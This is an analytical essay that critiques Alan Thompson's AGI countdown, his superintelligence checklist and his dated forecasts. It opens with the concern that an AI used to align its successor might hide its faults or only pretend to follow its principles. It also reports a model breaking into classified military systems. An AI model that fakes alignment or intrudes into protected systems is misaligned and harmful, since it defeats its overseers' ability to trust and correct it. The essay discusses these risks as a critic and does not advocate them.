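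This plan needs a trustworthy AI at the start. If people can't tell whether a system shares their goals, they can't safely rely on it to align its successor, and a more capable system could hide its faults better. Hinton's complaint strengthens this objection, because a model with only a coat of paint is a poor choice for aligning another. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* directly rejects Thompson's position, arguing that safety won't be solved on its own or by an "AI scientist". It also argues that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence, so its objection doesn't depend on believing that AI will kill everyone.

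Thompson came closest to an answer in mid-2024, when he praised Anthropic. He thought the company had been smarter than its rivals because it used AI, not "flawed humans", to judge a model's responses. The method does reduce the need for human raters, but people still guided it at an earlier stage, by writing and choosing the principles the AI used to judge the responses. Some of those principles came from the UN's declaration of human rights. Thompson doesn't explain how anyone would find out if the AI judge had misunderstood the principles or was only pretending to follow them.

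A second objection would stand even if superintelligence did fix all its own faults. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger is the power such a system would confer and the easier path it would open to dangerous technologies. A perfectly obedient system could still help someone build a weapon. Thompson's mid-2026 report includes an example of that kind of power. He repeats a report in *The Economist* that Claude Mythos Preview took only hours to break into almost all the classified American military and intelligence systems it was tried on. He lists this as a growing metric, alongside user numbers and revenue.

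When Thompson does complain about power, he usually complains about access. In 2023 he accused OpenAI of cronyism for letting favoured companies use GPT-4 months before everyone else, and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, cited the complaint in a discussion of competition. In June 2026, as companies and governments restricted the strongest models, he called the "banning of frontier models" the real story of the month and worried about the people who would be shut out.

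## The AGI countdown, the ASI checklist and the forecasts

The AGI and ASI scores at the top of each edition of The Memo come from two long logs on Thompson's website. The first, *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI* (2020–2026), lists AI news items, each with a date, a summary and often a new percentage. Thompson credits the first 10 per cent to Alan Turing and other founders of the field. The score reaches 20 per cent in August 2017, when Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and 30 per cent in 2020 with GPT-3.

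### How the countdown moves

Thompson reads about a new system, judges how much closer it brings AI to matching an average person, and adds a few points to the countdown or none. He publishes no formula. In May 2022 he added eight points for Gato, a DeepMind model that could play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. He added six for GPT-4 the following March.

He does name some fixed milestones. Around 60 per cent, a language model should be running an autonomous robot, and around 80 per cent, a machine should be able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee, a test proposed by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. But the score passed both milestones because of models with no body. Google's Gemini Ultra took it past 60 in December 2023 by doing well on a multiple-choice test, and OpenAI's o1 took it past 80 in September 2024. That month Thompson did record a robot from the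 company 1X making coffee in an unfamiliar house, but he gave it no points and put a question mark beside its use of the tools.

Thompson raised the AGI countdown from 97 to 98 per cent in July 2026 because of Gemini Robotics 2, Google DeepMind's humanoid control system. A robot running it succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 per cent of attempts to screw one in. It tied a rubbish bag in 44 per cent of attempts and picked objects up from the floor in 46 per cent. Thompson explains that these motions matter for assembling IKEA furniture, one of his tests of average human ability. He concedes that 36 per cent is below what an ordinary person manages and leaves the furniture test open.

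So he awarded a point for progress towards a test that no robot had passed. That is reasonable in a measure of progress, but it is unclear why this system earned a point when others didn't. In May a model from Genesis AI cooked a dish in more than 20 steps. In June a robot system called T-Rex, from Berkeley, NVIDIA and Stanford, averaged 65 per cent across 12 tasks that included screwing in light bulbs and moving eggs. Thompson left the score at 97 both times. Yet in January he had raised it from 96 to 97 because Boston Dynamics and Google DeepMind announced a partnership to put Gemini models into humanoid robots. Success rates from different tests aren't directly comparable, but a plan to build something is weaker evidence than any of these demonstrations.

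It is also unclear what 100 per cent would mean. Alongside his average-human definition of AGI, Thompson gives a "slightly stricter" one, a machine that understands the world as well as "any human, in practically every field" and can act in it physically. His short version is a machine "as good or better than a human in every aspect". If "any human" includes surgeons and builders, the stricter definition is much harder to meet, since by his own description the median human cannot build a house. A score of 98 per cent only makes sense under the average-human definition, and even then it seems too high for a robot that usually fails to fit a light bulb.

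### The slowdown after 2024

| Date | AGI countdown | Rise since the previous reading |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 39% | |
| December 2023 | 64% | 25 points |
| December 2024 | 88% | 24 points |
| December 2025 | 96% | 8 points |
| July 2026 | 98% | 2 points in seven months |

In 2023 and 2024 the score rose by about two points a month. At that rate, the countdown would have gained its last 12 points in six months and reached 100 per cent around the middle of 2025. At the 2026 rate, the last two points would take until early 2027.

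Some of Thompson's readers made their own projections, which he reprints on the page. In June 2023, Dennis Xiloj gave the milestones to GPT-4, which predicted AGI by 18 July 2025. When he asked again that December, it predicted AGI by 26 January 2025. A reader called SecretMan projected July 2026, and another, BeginningInfluence55, fitted a more conservative curve that reached 100 per cent in October 2026. The countdown stood at 88 per cent on 26 January 2025, 94 per cent in July 2025 and 98 per cent in July 2026. It was still at 98 per cent in mid-August, two months before the last projected date. Curves fitted to Thompson's judgements can only predict his future judgements, so these projections are little evidence about AI itself.

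Thompson attributes the slowdown mainly to AI's lack of a body. When xAI's Grok 4 took the lead on several tests in July 2025, he left the score at 94 per cent and said it would not change until AI gained more of an average person's abilities, for example through a robot body. One reader objected that Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for being unable to move. Thompson replied that coping with a new physical situation is part of intelligence, that Hawking had full use of his body for more than twenty years, and that IQ tests for children involve handling blocks and toys.

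The point about Hawking's youth concerns how a person learns, but a machine might learn the same things from recordings of other people's experience. A simpler defence for Thompson is that many ordinary jobs are physical, and a machine that can't do them can't do what an average person does. The countdown doesn't need to settle whether that makes the machine less intelligent.

Thompson added some of the late points for advances other than embodiment. In March 2025 he added one for the Sakana AI workshop paper, and in November he added another for a Google design meant to let models keep learning after training. He has also raised his standards. He added four points for OpenAI's video generator Sora in February 2024, but only one for control of a whole humanoid in 2026. In February 2025 he wrote that the countdown would reach 100 per cent "as soon as" multimodal models and humanoid bodies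 came together. Later that month the robotics company Figure demonstrated Helix, which seems to be that combination, but he raised the score only from 88 to 90.

A point in 2026 therefore seems to represent much more progress than a point in 2023. Thompson may have created this problem by scoring the early years too generously. He had awarded 88 points by the end of 2024, which left only 12 for most of robotics. This makes the percentage a poor guide to how much work remains and unsuitable for predicting a date.

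"Conservative" is a fair description in one respect. In March 2026, Mark Gubrud, who says he invented the term AGI, and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both declared that AGI had arrived. Thompson recorded their statements but left his score at 97.

### A rival score

In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who created the MMLU benchmark, and his colleagues published *A Definition of AGI*, which put GPT-4 at 27 per cent of the way to AGI and GPT-5 at about 58 per cent. Thompson's countdown was at 95 per cent, but that figure includes robots. A closer comparison is the 88 per cent he gave for OpenAI's o3, which he treats as comparable to GPT-5, and that is still about 30 points higher. Thompson published a response with four objections.

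Thompson complains that the paper sets the wrong target, because it measures AI against a well-educated, highly proficient person, and AGI "has always been about median capabilities". He is right that a higher bar produces a lower score, so the two percentages measure progress toward different targets. But he is wrong about "always". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reviews proposed tests going back to Alan Turing's and concludes that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. Thompson also accuses Hendrycks's team of moving the goalposts, but he uses two definitions of AGI himself, and the stricter one, with its "any human", sets a higher bar than a well-educated person.

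Thompson next objects that the paper relies on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into a set of broad abilities, and he cites critics who consider the theory incoherent. The theory is disputed, but mainly as an explanation of people's test scores. A list of separate abilities can still be useful for assessing AI, which, as Thompson accepts, is excellent at some and poor at others. On the same page, he supports embodiment by citing the fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet test, which itself applies the theory. He offers no better model of intelligence as the basis for his own percentages.

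The paper also leaves out physical abilities, which Thompson calls "a fundamental misunderstanding". This is his best objection if AGI means doing everything an average person can do, but leaving them out isn't a misunderstanding if the aim is to measure only thinking. The omission can't explain the gap between the scores. Thompson says physical ability is what AI still lacks, so leaving it out should have made the paper's score higher than his.

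Finally, he accuses the paper of bias because its authors include a long-time critic of AI from New York University. This is a weak argument. He doesn't identify any score that the critic's involvement distorted, and by the same logic readers could dismiss the countdown because Thompson sells a newsletter about rapid AI progress.

The two scales show more similar rates of progress. Between GPT-4 and the GPT-5 generation, AI gained 31 points on the paper's scale and 40 on Thompson's.

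### The checklist for superintelligence

*Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)* (Thompson, 2024), the basis for the second score, lists 50 achievements Thompson was looking forward to. Some are fairly modest, such as a million people receiving personal education from AI. Others include the end of national borders, faster-than-light travel and a life satisfaction of ten out of ten for most people. Many of these depend on politics as much as intelligence, and faster-than-light travel may be physically impossible, in which case no AI could score 50.

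Only full achievements count towards the score, but Thompson also marks items as partially achieved, and he does so generously. After adding nine partial marks for the Genesis Mission, a US government science programme, he explained in August 2026 that such marks can reflect funded programmes and research infrastructure. In October he gave partial credit for "First planet other than Earth colonized" because amateurs using Claude had found signs of unknown planets, the nearest 116 light years away. He has also given partial credit towards 100 million autonomous surgeries for a single operation on a mouse. He logged his own submission to a South Australian royal commission on AI under three items, but labelled it "INFO only".

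In his retrospectives, Thompson reported 13 partial achievements in December 2024 and 18 a year later. The first figure is hard to reconstruct because his log has dated entries for only two items before 2025. But he does correct himself, and in November 2026 he withdrew an entry about AI agents discovering a Maya site, after learning that archaeologists had already mapped it.

In December 2024 Thompson expected no movement on the ASI checklist until the AGI countdown reached 100 per cent, and he repeated this in the newsletter's header in January 2026. The count of fully achieved items stayed at zero until May 2026, when he marked two as achieved with the countdown at 97 per cent.

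Both were for the same result, on a question Paul Erdős raised in 1946 about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that a suitably scaled square grid was essentially the best arrangement. An internal OpenAI model found an infinite family of better arrangements, in which the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n to the power 1.014. Thompson counted this as both the first major new mathematical proof and the first major conjecture resolved. He had announced in January that he would stop tracking AI solutions to Erdős's problems on the checklist, but this one was important enough for an exception.

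His expectation failed because of how he defined his terms. He defines AGI as requiring a body, but a model can prove theorems without one, so it could do expert mathematics while robots still struggled with light bulbs.

Thompson stopped tracking mathematics that same month, and by August he was calling it solved. The checklist's only two mathematics items have both been achieved, so his decision to stop tracking could not affect the score. His claim that mathematics was solved looked less rash by the end of October. By then OpenAI had published more than 700 AI proofs, and its models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. Computer scientists had relied on this assumption about how long certain problems must take to solve for about 30 years.

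The entries Thompson added between June and late November 2026 don't mark a third item as achieved, so the score stayed at 2 out of 50. He is surprisingly strict, and still marks "First new discovery" as only partially achieved even though he has logged dozens of discoveries under it, including a proof that the accepted theory of the strong nuclear force is mathematically sound. AI has probably done more than his full marks indicate but less than his partial marks imply.

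### A shortcut to superintelligence

Thompson also has a much simpler rule, under which a model that scores above 50 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam and above 90 per cent on GPQA is likely to be an ASI system. Claude Opus 4.6 became the first to qualify in February 2026, with scores of 53.1 and 91.3 per cent. Thompson called it an early ASI model but noted that it couldn't keep learning after training. He has since described Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra as early ASI systems too.

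Both tests consist of questions whose answers people already know, so they can't show whether a model makes discoveries or carries out long projects. The GPQA threshold is also ten points above Thompson's own ceiling for that test, though that ceiling is probably too low. His ceiling of 51.3 per cent for Humanity's Last Exam also looks too low, since Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent with tools in November 2026. He doesn't say whether Opus 4.6 had tools.

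Thompson's definition of ASI also changed. In the retrospectives of December 2024 and December 2025, ASI meant a system beyond the brightest human minds. By June 2026, he was defining it as one that performs "at the level of an expert human in practically any field", which is a lower standard. The two definitions overlapped, as he had already linked ASI with expert performance in his October 2025 response to Hendrycks, and the checklist page still contains both. The change matters for Opus 4.6 because high scores on specialist questions are some evidence of expert knowledge but very little evidence of a mind beyond every human's.

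In February 2026, Thompson put AI at 97 per cent of average human ability, counted none of his 50 signs of superintelligence as achieved, and considered AI probably superintelligent already. A reader's impression would depend heavily on which of these assessments they saw.

### The forecasts with dates

The table marks his main forecasts as of early December 2026.

| Made | Forecast | Mark |
|---|---|---|
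| December 2024 | Advances in 2025 will reveal AGI | Missed |
| December 2024 | ASI will follow closely | Untestable |
| December 2024 | xAI will pull ahead "very soon" | Met, briefly |
| December 2024 and January 2026 | No movement on the checklist before AGI | Missed |
| Before June 2026 | AI text output will match human output by June 2026 | Untestable so far |
| June 2026 | AI will produce 600 trillion tokens a day by the end of 2026 | Open |
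| June 2026 | AI will produce 6 quadrillion tokens a day by the end of 2027 | Open |

The AGI forecast failed on Thompson's own scale, which ended 2025 at 96 per cent, though other people would mark it differently. After GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Huang said again that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he thought so too. AGI Society pointed out that neither man gave a definition or a test, but its review includes a striking result from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human on 96 per cent of levels. The benchmark's makers caution that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. If AGI means only mental abilities, Thompson may have been early by a year or so.

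Whether the ASI half of the forecast was right depends on the definition of ASI. Opus 4.6 passed Thompson's test-score rule 14 months after the forecast, which is close enough. But when he made the forecast in December 2024, he meant a system beyond the smartest humans, and he had no agreed way of recognising one.

Thompson predicted that xAI would take the lead because of its huge Colossus supercomputer. Seven months later he listed Grok 4 as the new state of the art, but by December 2025 the top scores he reported on Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA belonged to OpenAI and Google. He had set no deadline or measure, so even a short lead has to count as fulfilling the prediction.

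Thompson's token forecasts are more specific: AI output will reach 600 trillion tokens a day by the end of December 2026, then grow tenfold during 2027. If AI matched his figure for human output, 176 trillion tokens a day, in June 2026, it would have to grow 3.4-fold by the end of December. Both forecasts then imply that output doubles about every three and a half months. No worldwide measurement exists yet for June, and companies often count the text a model reads along with the text it writes. If the Chinese figure behind his forecast includes both, actual output was much lower.

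Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of 18 months of AI forecasts makes Thompson's record look better. Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, were among the furthest off. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd counted $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Thompson's AGI forecast puts him closest to the company leaders. His forecast was too early, but someone who took his general expectation of fast progress seriously in 2024 would have been better prepared than someone who trusted the superforecasters.

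Thompson collects other people's underestimates of AI. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao said that AI would not be good enough for that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and four weeks later models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal level. Thompson cites this as proof of how badly humans understand exponential growth. Tao was badly wrong, but he had named a competition and a year, so anyone could check his forecast. Only Thompson's forecasts about tokens are as specific, and nobody directly measures the quantity they predict.
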